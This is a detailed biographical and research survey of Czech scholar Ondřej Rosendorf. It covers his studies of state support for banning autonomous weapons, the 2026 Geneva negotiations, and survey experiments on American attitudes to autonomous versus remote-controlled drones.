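# Ondřej Rosendorf: career and research on autonomous weapons and arms control

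## Training, posts and colleagues

Ondřej Rosendorf is a Czech scholar of international relations who studies why states try to ban new weapons and what the public thinks of using them. He earned his degrees at Charles University in Prague and works at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH). He specialises in autonomous weapons. He and two colleagues from Prague, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, have also written on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and military alliances.

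An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Official texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", and campaigners say "killer robot". A remote-controlled drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human pilot still decides what to hit.

Rosendorf finds this kind of definition too wide. In *Robotičtí terminátoři na Ukrajině neválčí, poslední rozhodnutí pořád dělá člověk*, an interview that the Czech weekly Respekt published on 27 July 2026, he pointed out that the Red Cross version includes systems that armies have operated for decades. It covers the Shahed attack drones that Russia and Iran use, and potentially many cruise missiles. Experts have in mind a weapon that goes further and decides for itself whom to attack and who counts as a legitimate target. He said there was no evidence that anyone had used such a weapon.

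That last remark should now be read with some care. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), a summary of an op-ed by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that his side could count on everything in the selected area being dead. The swarm was plainly an autonomous weapon on the wide definition, but it is less clear whether it was one on Rosendorf's narrower definition, because a machine that attacks whatever it finds in an area chosen by people may not have judged who is a legitimate target.

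Preventive arms control means limits or bans that states agree on before a weapon is widely deployed. The usual precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies widely used them. The ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. When the treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, governments still had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, as the Asser Institute noted.

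Rosendorf studies public opinion mainly through survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a text and compare their answers. Some respondents might read that a weapon is prone to mistake civilians for soldiers, while others read the same story without that warning. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be much alike in age, politics and everything else. If approval then differs by more than chance would produce, the warning is the likely cause. The method's weakness is that respondents are judging an invented case, in no danger themselves, and might judge a real war differently.

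### From Prague to Hamburg

Rosendorf earned his master's degree in security studies and international relations, with honours, at Charles University. His thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), was already about autonomous weapons. In it, he studied the positions of states in UN discussions and forecast a moderate outcome, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. Smetana was his adviser and Nikola Hynek the referee, so Rosendorf and Smetana had worked together for at least three years before their first joint article.

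As a student, he also spent time at the Australian National University in Canberra and the University of Copenhagen, though the exact dates are uncertain. Both stays appear in *Ondřej Rosendorf*, a profile last updated on 24 March 2020 by the Association for International Affairs (AMO), a Prague foreign-policy think tank. The profile also lists internships at the Czech embassy in Canberra, the Ministry of Defence and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. His list of internships later included NATO. He was also a research fellow at AMO for a time, working on the security, legal and ethical implications of military technology.

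By March 2020 he had begun a doctorate in international relations at Charles University and was working at the university's Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP). He received the doctorate in March 2024, according to his English staff page at IFSH, *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*. Two articles that he wrote alone date from his doctoral years. One is about which states support a ban on autonomous weapons. The other examines why pairs of governments sign "strategic partnerships" and whether these replace alliances or accompany them. Both themes match the research focus given in PRCP's *Ondřej Rosendorf*, which covers preventive arms control, military innovation and international cooperation.

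He may have joined IFSH before he finished his doctorate. The Prague centre's profile describes him as both a research fellow in Hamburg and a PhD student, but it also calls him a postdoctoral researcher. Someone evidently revised the profile in pieces, so it doesn't establish when he joined. In Hamburg he works on the Arms Control and Emerging Technologies project, where he focuses on autonomous weapons. He has kept his ties to Prague. IFSH also describes him as a researcher at PRCP, and Charles University's *Mgr. Ondřej Rosendorf, Ph.D*, a staff listing saved in April 2026, places him in the Department of North American Studies.

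Dated records from 2026 point to Rosendorf working in Hamburg. IFSH identified him as a researcher on its arms control project in a news item of 25 February, *The Unintended Consequences of German Deterrence*, and still listed him on its staff page on 26 July. The next day, the weekly Respekt published an interview that introduced him as a security expert from the University of Hamburg. He reportedly now holds a post at Bundeswehr University Munich. No record of that post turned up, though he may have moved after that summer.

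### Smetana, Vranka and the laboratory

Smetana is a political scientist and the head of PRCP. His early projects concerned threats and prohibitions more than public opinion. His academic CV (Smetana, 2024) lists a 2013–2016 Czech Science Foundation project on "global prohibition regimes", the international rules that outlaw a practice everywhere, and a 2014–2016 project, which he led, on nuclear weapons and tacit threats in international crises. Much of his later public opinion research with Rosendorf is based on the same questions of whether people regard certain weapons as forbidden and what happens when a leader hints at using one.

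Smetana had also gained experience with opinion surveys by the time the three began publishing together. An earlier version of his CV, Smetana (2023), lists 2021 work with the political scientist Michal Onderco comparing what the German public and elites think of the US nuclear weapons in Europe. Another article, with Onderco and two further co-authors, reports a survey on when the Dutch would want to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The group has continued to compare public and elite opinion. Rosendorf names both as research interests, and in 2024 he, Smetana and Vranka published a comparison of British citizens with members of parliament.

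Vranka leads an experimental laboratory and is based at Charles University's Institute of Communication Studies and Journalism, according to the university's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* His contribution is clearest in an article that he and Smetana published without Rosendorf in 2021, on how "moral foundations" shape public approval of nuclear, chemical and conventional strikes. Moral foundations theory comes from psychology and holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct intuitions, including concern about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. With this theory, researchers can test which intuition leads a person to object to a weapon, while an ordinary poll would show only that the person objects. Political scientists have also borrowed heavily from psychology's long tradition of experiments on judgment.

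Rosendorf is also a researcher at the Experimental Lab for International Security Studies, which Charles University funds. The lab runs controlled experiments on questions about war and weapons that scholars long studied mainly through history and theory.

A recent study by the three men used such an experiment. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* reports that each participant read a fictional account of armed aggression against an unnamed country. The researchers varied four attributes, including whether the victim had a military alliance with the participant's own country. Each attribute had two values, which makes 16 versions of the story. Eight versions mention an alliance and eight do not, and the other three attributes are balanced across the two halves. The researchers can estimate the effect of an alliance by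 comparing average support for intervention between the halves, and can use the same respondents to estimate the effects of the other attributes. This requires far fewer people than four separate experiments of the same precision.

Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann preregistered their 2026 experiment on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect answers. This leaves them less room to try many analyses and report only the one that worked, though it does not make a scenario more realistic.

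The three also belong to a larger group at Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP) that studies how artificial intelligence, machine learning and cyber capabilities affect arms control, warfare and the stability of relations between armed powers. PRCP's *Emerging disruptive technologies* lists twelve people in the group, including Onderco.

### Who leads which papers

Rosendorf's publications show a division of labour. The table below lists the journal articles up to 2025 from the German version of his IFSH staff page, *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*, and the two articles from 2026. The years are those IFSH gives. Other lists may differ by a year because some articles came out online the year before they were printed.

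| Year | Subject | Order of authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | State support for a ban on autonomous weapons | Rosendorf alone |
| 2021 | Public opinion and nuclear abolition | Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka |
| 2022 | Ethical judgments about autonomous weapons | Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka |
| 2022 | Strength of the nuclear and chemical "taboos" | Smetana, Vranka, Rosendorf |
| 2023 | How far attitudes to autonomous weapons can shift | Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka |
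| 2023 | Ambiguous nuclear threats | Smetana, Vranka, Rosendorf |
| 2023 | Strategic partnerships between governments | Rosendorf alone |
| 2024 | British public and parliamentarians on nuclear and chemical strikes | Smetana, Vranka, Rosendorf |
| 2025 | Public support for arms control in NATO countries | Smetana, Vranka, Rosendorf |
| 2026 | Autonomous weapons in four countries | Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka, Dahlmann |
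| 2026 | Alliances and support for military intervention | Smetana, Vranka, Rosendorf |

Rosendorf is first author of all four articles about autonomous weapons. Smetana is first author of four of the five about nuclear or chemical weapons and arms control in the nuclear age, all but the 2021 article on nuclear abolition. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka wrote nine of the eleven articles together, and Vranka is not first author of any of those nine.

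Author order is imperfect evidence of who did the work. The order "Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka" is alphabetical and could simply mean that the three shared the credit equally, but they do not always list their names alphabetically, since Smetana sometimes comes first. The 2026 article on autonomous weapons is not alphabetical either, or Dahlmann would have come first. It seems reasonable to treat the research on autonomous weapons as Rosendorf's own programme, carried out with colleagues, and most of the nuclear research as Smetana's, with Rosendorf as a regular partner.

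## Studies of state behaviour on weapons bans and partnerships

Rosendorf's research on governments begins with his master's thesis. For its forecast, he studied what states had said about autonomous weapons in three UN forums: the Human Rights Council, the General Assembly's First Committee (which deals with disarmament) and the CCW. He estimated where each government stood through content analysis, a method in which a researcher defines categories and assigns each text to one. For example, a speech demanding a prohibition would fall into a different category from one calling new law premature.

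He used the median voter theorem to turn these positions into a forecast. If all the options lie on one line and every voter prefers whichever option is closer to its own position, the middle voter's position beats every other option in a majority vote. The table illustrates this by showing how five invented states, placed on a line from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban), would choose between pairs of options.

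| State | Own position | 5 or 8? | 5 or 2? | 5 or no rules (0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

C is the middle state, and its position wins every vote by three to two. The forecast for the real states was also a middle position, either a framework convention or a moratorium. Rosendorf classed both as hybrid regulation with moderate obligations. A framework convention sets out principles and leaves the detailed rules for later.

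The CCW decides by consensus, so in the last column either A or B can block position 5, since both would rather have no rules than accept it. Even if A softened its position from 0 to 1, it would accept only proposals below 2, because anything stricter would be further from its position than no rules. The least willing state therefore limits what can be agreed, and a forecast for the CCW should start from that state.

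The median is more useful if the willing states leave and write their own treaty, as governments did for antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. If C, D and E met alone, the middle state would be D, and the treaty would be stricter than the one all five would have chosen by majority, but it would not bind A or B.

A second difficulty is that governments' positions may not fit on a single line. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely voice in the UN debate, so their only choice seems to be for or against a treaty. A government might want a strict ban on weapons that target people but no new limits on systems that shoot down missiles. Such a government is hard to place on the line, and once positions vary along two or more dimensions, usually no option beats all the others.

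### Which states support a ban

Three years later, Rosendorf turned from the likely outcome to the reasons behind each state's position in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), published in Contemporary Security Policy. The paper treats preventive arms control as a response that states make in advance to military innovation. A government that sees a new weapon coming can invest in it or try to stop everyone from having it. A state that could not have built the weapon anyway gives up little under a ban, which also holds back richer rivals. Rosendorf therefore expected states to favour a ban when they lack the capacity or the incentive to innovate.

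He tested this on a dataset of countries' positions at a single point in time, when some 30 supported a ban. Countries with greater financial and technological capacities were less likely to support one, as the theory implies.

This suggests that many supporters were renouncing weapons they could never have had. But factors other than self-interest also mattered. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support a ban, as were states with high "socialisation" in certain arms control regimes, the idea being that governments come to share the norms of agreements they take part in for years.

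More surprisingly, mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, were more likely to support a ban than either democracies or autocracies. Elected governments may want autonomous weapons to keep their soldiers out of danger, and autocrats may want weapons that, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse orders. Perhaps both motives are weaker in mixed regimes, but that is a guess.

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) lists the 30 countries that had called for a ban by then, and the list fits the theory fairly well. None of the 30 was a member of NATO. The report also names six countries as heavy investors in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only China had called for a ban, and it wanted to outlaw the use of the weapons but not their development or production.

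Thirty supporters provide limited evidence. Fifteen of those on the same list are Latin American, and governments in that region consult one another. Argentina spoke for the whole Latin American and Caribbean group when the Human Rights Council discussed the weapons in 2013. If one government's decision influences its neighbours, the 30 decisions provide less information than 30 independent ones would. Anything else the region has in common can also be mistaken for a cause. By a rough rule in statistics, a study needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each explanatory variable, so 30 supporters would be enough for three variables. Rosendorf's findings concern at least five, which is a reason to be cautious about any single result.

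It is also not obvious which governments count as supporters of a ban. Canada's prime minister had instructed his foreign minister to advance efforts towards one, but Canadian officials had not backed a treaty. The Czech Republic, Rosendorf's country, wanted meaningful human control over any decision to kill but did not support new law to require it. Any coding that divides such governments into supporters and others loses some of these distinctions.

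The largest gap is that comparing rich and poor countries in one period cannot show that a country turns against a ban as it grows richer. It also cannot show whether a government's investment in the weapons or its view of them came first. A government might oppose a ban because it has invested in the weapons, or might not have invested because it already had doubts about them.

Rosendorf concludes that Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States will be exceedingly difficult to bring in if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. This comes from the end of the article, as quoted by a reader on Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research.

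### What states decided in Geneva

Support has grown a great deal since then. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, cites a count by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research in which 129 of 195 countries favoured a legally binding instrument, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided. Human Rights Watch (2025) also reported that more than 120 countries supported negotiating a treaty.

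These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 30, because a binding instrument might ban some autonomous weapons and only regulate others. Still, many governments evidently changed position within a few years, and wealth and technology are unlikely to explain this because they change slowly. Belgium, for example, had not explicitly proposed new international law in 2019, but in 2026 it was one of seven countries that proposed starting negotiations. The 2021 article seems more useful for predicting which states will hold out than when the others will join.

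A stricter count includes only the states that were ready to begin negotiating. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. That month a group of government experts finished three years of work on a text that could serve as a starting point for negotiations. The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. However, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable.

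The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, which could be binding or optional, and that an expert group will report back in 2028. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

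Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group on the losing side, gives a more detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", and during the night this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. The draft still contained the word "negotiate" at around two in the morning, but by half past three delegates had replaced it with "elaborate" and removed a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

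In his thesis, eight years before that night, Rosendorf forecast a hybrid regulation of moderate strength. Drafts of roughly that kind appeared once the majority began looking for a compromise, and France had also called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. He seems to have predicted quite well where a compromise would lie, but it could not be adopted because Russia would not accept even a moderate text. The forecast could still come true in 2028, since the instrument's contents are not settled, but the same reluctant states would have to consent.

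The 2021 article predicted well which countries would resist binding rules. Russia led the resistance, and two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, South Korea and Israel also resisted, along with the United Kingdom, Japan and Turkey. The prediction was fairly safe, because Russia and the United States had already rejected treaty talks in 2019. The theory has more trouble explaining the countries that pushed for negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand are all wealthy, so for the theory to fit, a humanitarian orientation would have to outweigh their capacity to innovate.

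The week in Geneva also casts some doubt on the article's advice. If insistence on prohibition kept the military powers away, a softer demand should have brought them closer. The majority gave up a binding protocol and then the mention of prohibitions, but Russia still refused to "negotiate". Løvold relays a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. One conference is weak evidence, but it suggests that some governments object to any binding rules, not only to a ban.

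Reactions differed on how much the parties had achieved. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, praised the outcome as a significant achievement but admitted that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

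Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty, points to Article 8 of the CCW as another route for the majority. Under that article, any party can propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference is convened if a majority of at least 65 parties agrees. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough, but they would have to agree again when the UN Secretary-General formally asked them. Even then, they could not make Russia or the United States sign the resulting protocol.

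### The Respekt interview and the drones in Ukraine

All of this research treats autonomous weapons as a future technology, so it matters whether armies already use them. In the headline of its July 2026 interview with Rosendorf, Respekt stated that robotic terminators are not fighting in Ukraine and that a human still makes the final decision. The interview was prompted by Ukraine's new battalions of ground robots, which carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and reportedly can hold captured ground.

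The headline was stronger than what Rosendorf said. He told Respekt that the robots at the front are generally uncrewed systems, such as drones, that an operator controls remotely or that have some automated or autonomous functions. He said that autonomy may enter at various steps but that no machine walks the battlefield deciding for itself whom to shoot, which does not quite mean that a person approves every strike.

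*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases that are hard to reconcile with the headline. One is the drone swarm near Bakhmut, which the press had reported in June, a month before the interview. The other is a Russian strike in the Zaporizhzhia region in July that killed three civilians. The operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

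Neither case clearly refutes what Rosendorf said, since the Zaporizhzhia drone was searching for fuel tanks and, like the swarm, may fall outside his narrower definition. But a treaty that adopted his definition might then not cover that drone, which killed three people after flying off to find its own target with no one able to call it back. The wider Red Cross definition would cover it, but would also cover older systems that most armies do not intend to give up.

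The two strikes also matter for the theory, because preventive arms control depends on states acting before they know what a weapon is worth to them. According to activists cited by ABC News, armies have used drones that strike independently only in select instances, so there may still be time for a preventive ban. But each use gives governments a better idea of what they would lose under one.

### Strategic partnerships

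Rosendorf's other study of governments, *Alliance Complements or Substitutes?* (2023), examines why pairs of states declare "strategic partnerships", which are informal agreements to cooperate on security, trade and other matters without any binding duty to defend each other. China and Russia have had one since 1996. Rosendorf searched the official websites of the G20 members for evidence of a partnership with every other country, and found 381 formed between 1993 and 2020. He then analysed the 3,515 pairs of countries for which he had data for 2014, 269 of which had a partnership. He counted two states as facing a "common threat" if both had been in a militarised dispute with the same third country during the previous ten years. He used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant, to separate the effects of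 threats and alliances from those of trade, differences in power and past conflict.

In the raw data, 21% of pairs with a common threat had a partnership, against 6% of other pairs. With other factors held constant, a common threat made no detectable difference on its own, but pairs that faced one and had no formal alliance were the most likely to have a partnership. This suggests that partnerships mainly stand in for alliances. But when Rosendorf separated strong alliances from weak ones, he found that, among pairs with a common threat, 39% of those in a weak alliance, such as a non-aggression pact, had a partnership, compared with 20% of those with no alliance and 11% of those in a defence pact. He argues that a partnership can reassure a weakly committed ally, but might look like a step down between states that have already promised to defend each other. This finding depends heavily on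 what counts as a weak alliance. In the data, joint membership of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe counts as a non-aggression pact, which makes the United States and Kazakhstan allies, though many scholars would say they have no alliance.

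## Experiments on public attitudes to autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite public opinion partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids means of warfare that offend the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that if most people find killing by machine abhorrent, using such machines would violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about how to read it, and a poll may be a poor measure of conscience. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agreed that the clause gives the public a say but warned that survey design can bias the answers.

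The figure campaigners have used most comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asked 18,795 adults in 26 countries in late 2018 about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports that 61% opposed it, 22% supported it and the rest were unsure. Opposition ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey. Two years later Ipsos found 62% opposed in 28 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The campaign for a ban commissioned both polls.

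People's reasons for objecting are harder to identify. Ipsos let opponents choose several concerns from a list. Of these opponents, 66% chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% expected technical failures. These answers do not show whether someone who chose all three would still object if the weapons were technically reliable. Pacifists would also count as opponents, although their objection has little to do with autonomy.

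Estimates of public support are also unreliable. Ipsos found 24% of Americans in favour in late 2018, while *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* gives 40.7% for the same year, falling to 31% in 2020. Much of the nearly 17-point gap between the 2018 figures must come from differences in wording and sampling.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to address these problems with an experiment published in 2016. Some of his American respondents read that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and others read that they would not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

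Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, disagreed with Horowitz in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that people's unprompted answers are the best guide to what they think, and that Horowitz had tested only scenarios favourable to the weapons. In a later exchange she added that he had made people think about military necessity and ignore harm to civilians, which amounted to asking them to switch off their consciences. Horowitz replied that no question is neutral, that many people have no settled opinion on the subject, and that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse, since Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed.

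They were partly measuring different things. An unprompted answer is a fair record of someone's first moral reaction, but it gives little idea of whether they would still hold that view after hearing arguments against it. Carpenter's complaint about civilians was a good one, though, and Rosendorf's experiments with Smetana and Vranka partly address it, because each is about civilian deaths.

### Blame for a strike that kills civilians

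In their first experiment, reported in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave US citizens descriptions of a military strike with civilian casualties. The versions differed in how autonomous the weapon was. As autonomy increased, respondents approved of the strike less and found it less ethical. The weapon's autonomy did not affect how much they blamed the commanders and operators.

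Civilians died whichever weapon was used, so fear of a future accident cannot easily explain the drop in approval. Respondents may have thought it was reckless or simply wrong to send a machine at all.

The finding on blame bears on the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Philosophers who raise it argue that the commander could not foresee the machine's choice and that the machine is not a moral agent. Ordinary Americans apparently see no such gap, or at least still hold the humans responsible. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself morally responsible for a war crime. This seems to conflict with the first finding, but people can blame a machine without blaming its commander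 any less. Neither result settles whether the blame is fair, which is what the philosophers dispute.

### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka published the most informative of these studies, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, in the journal *Security Studies* in 2023. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. The respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Both would keep the troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

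The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five versions. The control version gave no figures for the risk of target misidentification, or wrongly treating a civilian as a lawful target. Three versions cited data from previous operations that put the risk as equal for both drones, modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone, or much higher for it. The fifth combined equal risk with a statement that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The researchers kept the percentages low, guided partly by an estimate that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian. They did so because a strike likely to kill many more civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone the commander used.

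Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The main results for the other groups are odds ratios. If 16 people in one group choose the autonomous drone and 200 choose the other, the odds are 16 to 200, or 0.08. If 28 people in a second group choose it and 174 do not, the odds are 0.16, and the odds ratio between the groups is 2.0. Readers can work out the counts from the published group sizes, the 7% and the odds ratios, because only one set of whole numbers fits them all.

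| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figures given (control) | 16 of 216 | 7% | |
| Equal for both drones | 28 of 202 | 14% | 2.0, against control |
| Equal, with accountable officers | 31 of 189 | 16% | 1.2, against equal risk |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 117 of 188 | 62% | 10.2, against equal risk |
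| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 137 of 204 | 67% | 1.2, against modestly higher |

The share of respondents who chose the autonomous drone rose from 14% to 62%, or about four and a half times. The odds ratio of 10.2 is larger because it compares odds rather than shares. This is a very large effect for a few words in a survey. The further rise from 62% to 67% could easily be due to chance. Respondents seem to have considered which drone was safer for civilians but paid little attention to how much safer it was.

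The increase from 7% to 14% is less certain. It disappears when the researchers weight the sample to resemble the US population, or when they exclude people who could not recall the risk figures. If the increase is real, some respondents had assumed that the autonomous drone was more dangerous until they read otherwise. A supplementary survey supports this. In it, 300 other Americans read the control version and guessed that the risk of misidentification was around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

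That survey also allows a rough check on the experiment. Respondents' odds of choosing the autonomous drone were 3.6% higher for each point by which they rated it less risky relative to the other drone, assuming that the researchers measured the difference in percentage points. Closing the whole 18-point gap would then multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the 2.0 in the experiment.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that beliefs about accidents may be one of the main reasons for the aversion. Written answers from the control group support this, since most people who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned a worry about accidents. But the results in the table don't fit the conclusion well. When respondents read that the risks were equal, the aversion fell only slightly, and 86% still wanted the human pilot.

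The preference for a human is probably very common but, for many people, not very strong. A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. When the risks are equal, even a slight preference for a human settles the choice, so almost everyone picks the human. When the human pilot is more likely to kill civilians, about half of the respondents switch to the autonomous weapon. About a third stay with the human even when the difference in risk is large. Some of them may be acting on a firm principle, and others may have missed the figures or not believed them.

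### Accountability and dignity

Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference to their choice of drone. With this statement, 16% chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14% without it. A repeat of the comparison in a larger sample also found no detectable difference. In a second supplementary survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility, but these beliefs did not predict which drone they preferred. Only eight of the 216 people in the original control group mentioned accountability in their own words.

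This was perhaps a weak test, because the statement about officers covered the strike as a whole and so gave respondents no particular reason to switch drones. Still, together with the 2022 result on blame, the finding suggests that lawyers and philosophers worry more about the responsibility gap than the American public does.

To measure concern about dignity, the researchers surveyed the same people again a month later, and 836 of the 999 took part. They asked how far respondents agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described a prison system that was considering an autonomous execution machine, and asked whether the machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. Each person's score was the average of the three answers.

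People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This link was absent among those who had read that the remote-controlled drone posed a greater risk to civilians, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample. Agreeing that only humans should kill humans, an item used in the score, is also close to objecting to autonomous weapons, so the item would predict the choice of drone even if dignity played no part in that choice.

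When asked directly in the second supplementary survey, 71% of respondents saw no difference in dignity between death by one drone and by the other, yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. In the experiment's written answers, no participants used the word "dignity" or mentioned treating people as objects, but several made a moral point in plainer terms, for instance that humans have compassion and computers do not, or that killing should be done "by human hands".

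### Would the public abandon a ban?

*Algorithmic Aversion?* warns campaigners, based on the effect of risk, that if autonomous weapons prove better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians, the public will support them and a ban may be hard to sustain. The experiment supports a weaker version of this claim.

The respondents were Americans recruited through an online platform. Quotas kept the sample balanced by gender and party, but 63% of respondents had a degree, compared with 48% of the population. This is a minor limitation, because the effect of risk remained after weighting. The forced choice is a more serious one. Respondents who first answered "neither" then had to pick a drone anyway, so some of the 62% may have opposed the strike altogether.

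A person might also choose the more accurate drone for one strike, to spare a village, and still favour a treaty banning such weapons out of concern about arms races, accidental escalation or what other governments would do with the technology. The scenario included none of those concerns. Carpenter's earlier criticism of Horowitz applies here in a milder form, because the one new fact respondents were given favoured the autonomous drone.

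Participants also had no reason to doubt the accuracy figures they were given, because the experiment presented no competing claims. In a real debate, the armed forces would publish such figures, campaigners would dispute them, and the public would have to decide whom to believe.

On the other hand, the scenario left out an advantage that might increase support for the weapons. Both drones kept the troops safe, so respondents did not have to weigh their unease about the machine against the lives of their own soldiers, as they might if an enemy jammed the link between pilot and drone.

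The result shows fairly clearly that a campaign built on the claim that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers depends on that claim staying true. The three researchers do not conclude that regulation is pointless. They note that the technology may never outperform humans, and that part of the aversion seems unrelated to performance.

### The case for putting dignity first

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer had already made a similar point about the campaign in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). They observed that campaigners relied mainly on the principle of distinction, the rule in the laws of war that attackers must tell combatants from civilians. This argument had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. Unlike landmines, however, autonomous weapons may become able to make the distinction as software improves, and the argument would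 then lapse. Rosert and Sauer also disliked its implication that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians.

They proposed putting human dignity first. On this view, a machine that decides to kill wrongs its victim no matter how accurate it is, because it reduces a person to a data point and has no conception of what taking a life means. The objection covers soldiers as well as civilians, because both have equal dignity.

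Some critics reply that dignity is too vague to support a law. Rosert and Sauer answer that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, yet the laws of war depend on them. That seems fair, although armies and courts have had a long time to make those terms more precise.

Another reply is that the victim dies whether a human or a machine decides to kill. Rosert and Sauer maintain that the difference matters to the person dying, and even more to the society doing the killing, which may lose touch with its humanitarian norms if no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed. The argument about society is stronger, but it is a prediction about what happens to societies that delegate killing, and it would also count against some weapons that humans control from far away.

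Heller (2023) raises a broader objection in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, and he challenges that idea. One claim he disputes is that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Critics of the dignity argument also point out that human soldiers often fall short of the ideal to which its defenders compare machines, since a frightened or vengeful soldier, like a machine, may kill without thinking about the victim.

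Opinion data bear on Rosert and Sauer's other claim, that appeals to dignity would win over the public because people have a gut reaction to these weapons, though they cannot decide whether the moral argument is right. The gut reaction clearly exists, but Americans do not seem to connect it with dignity, and many set it aside when the human pilot is the greater danger to civilians. Campaigners might do better with respondents' own words about compassion and human hands.

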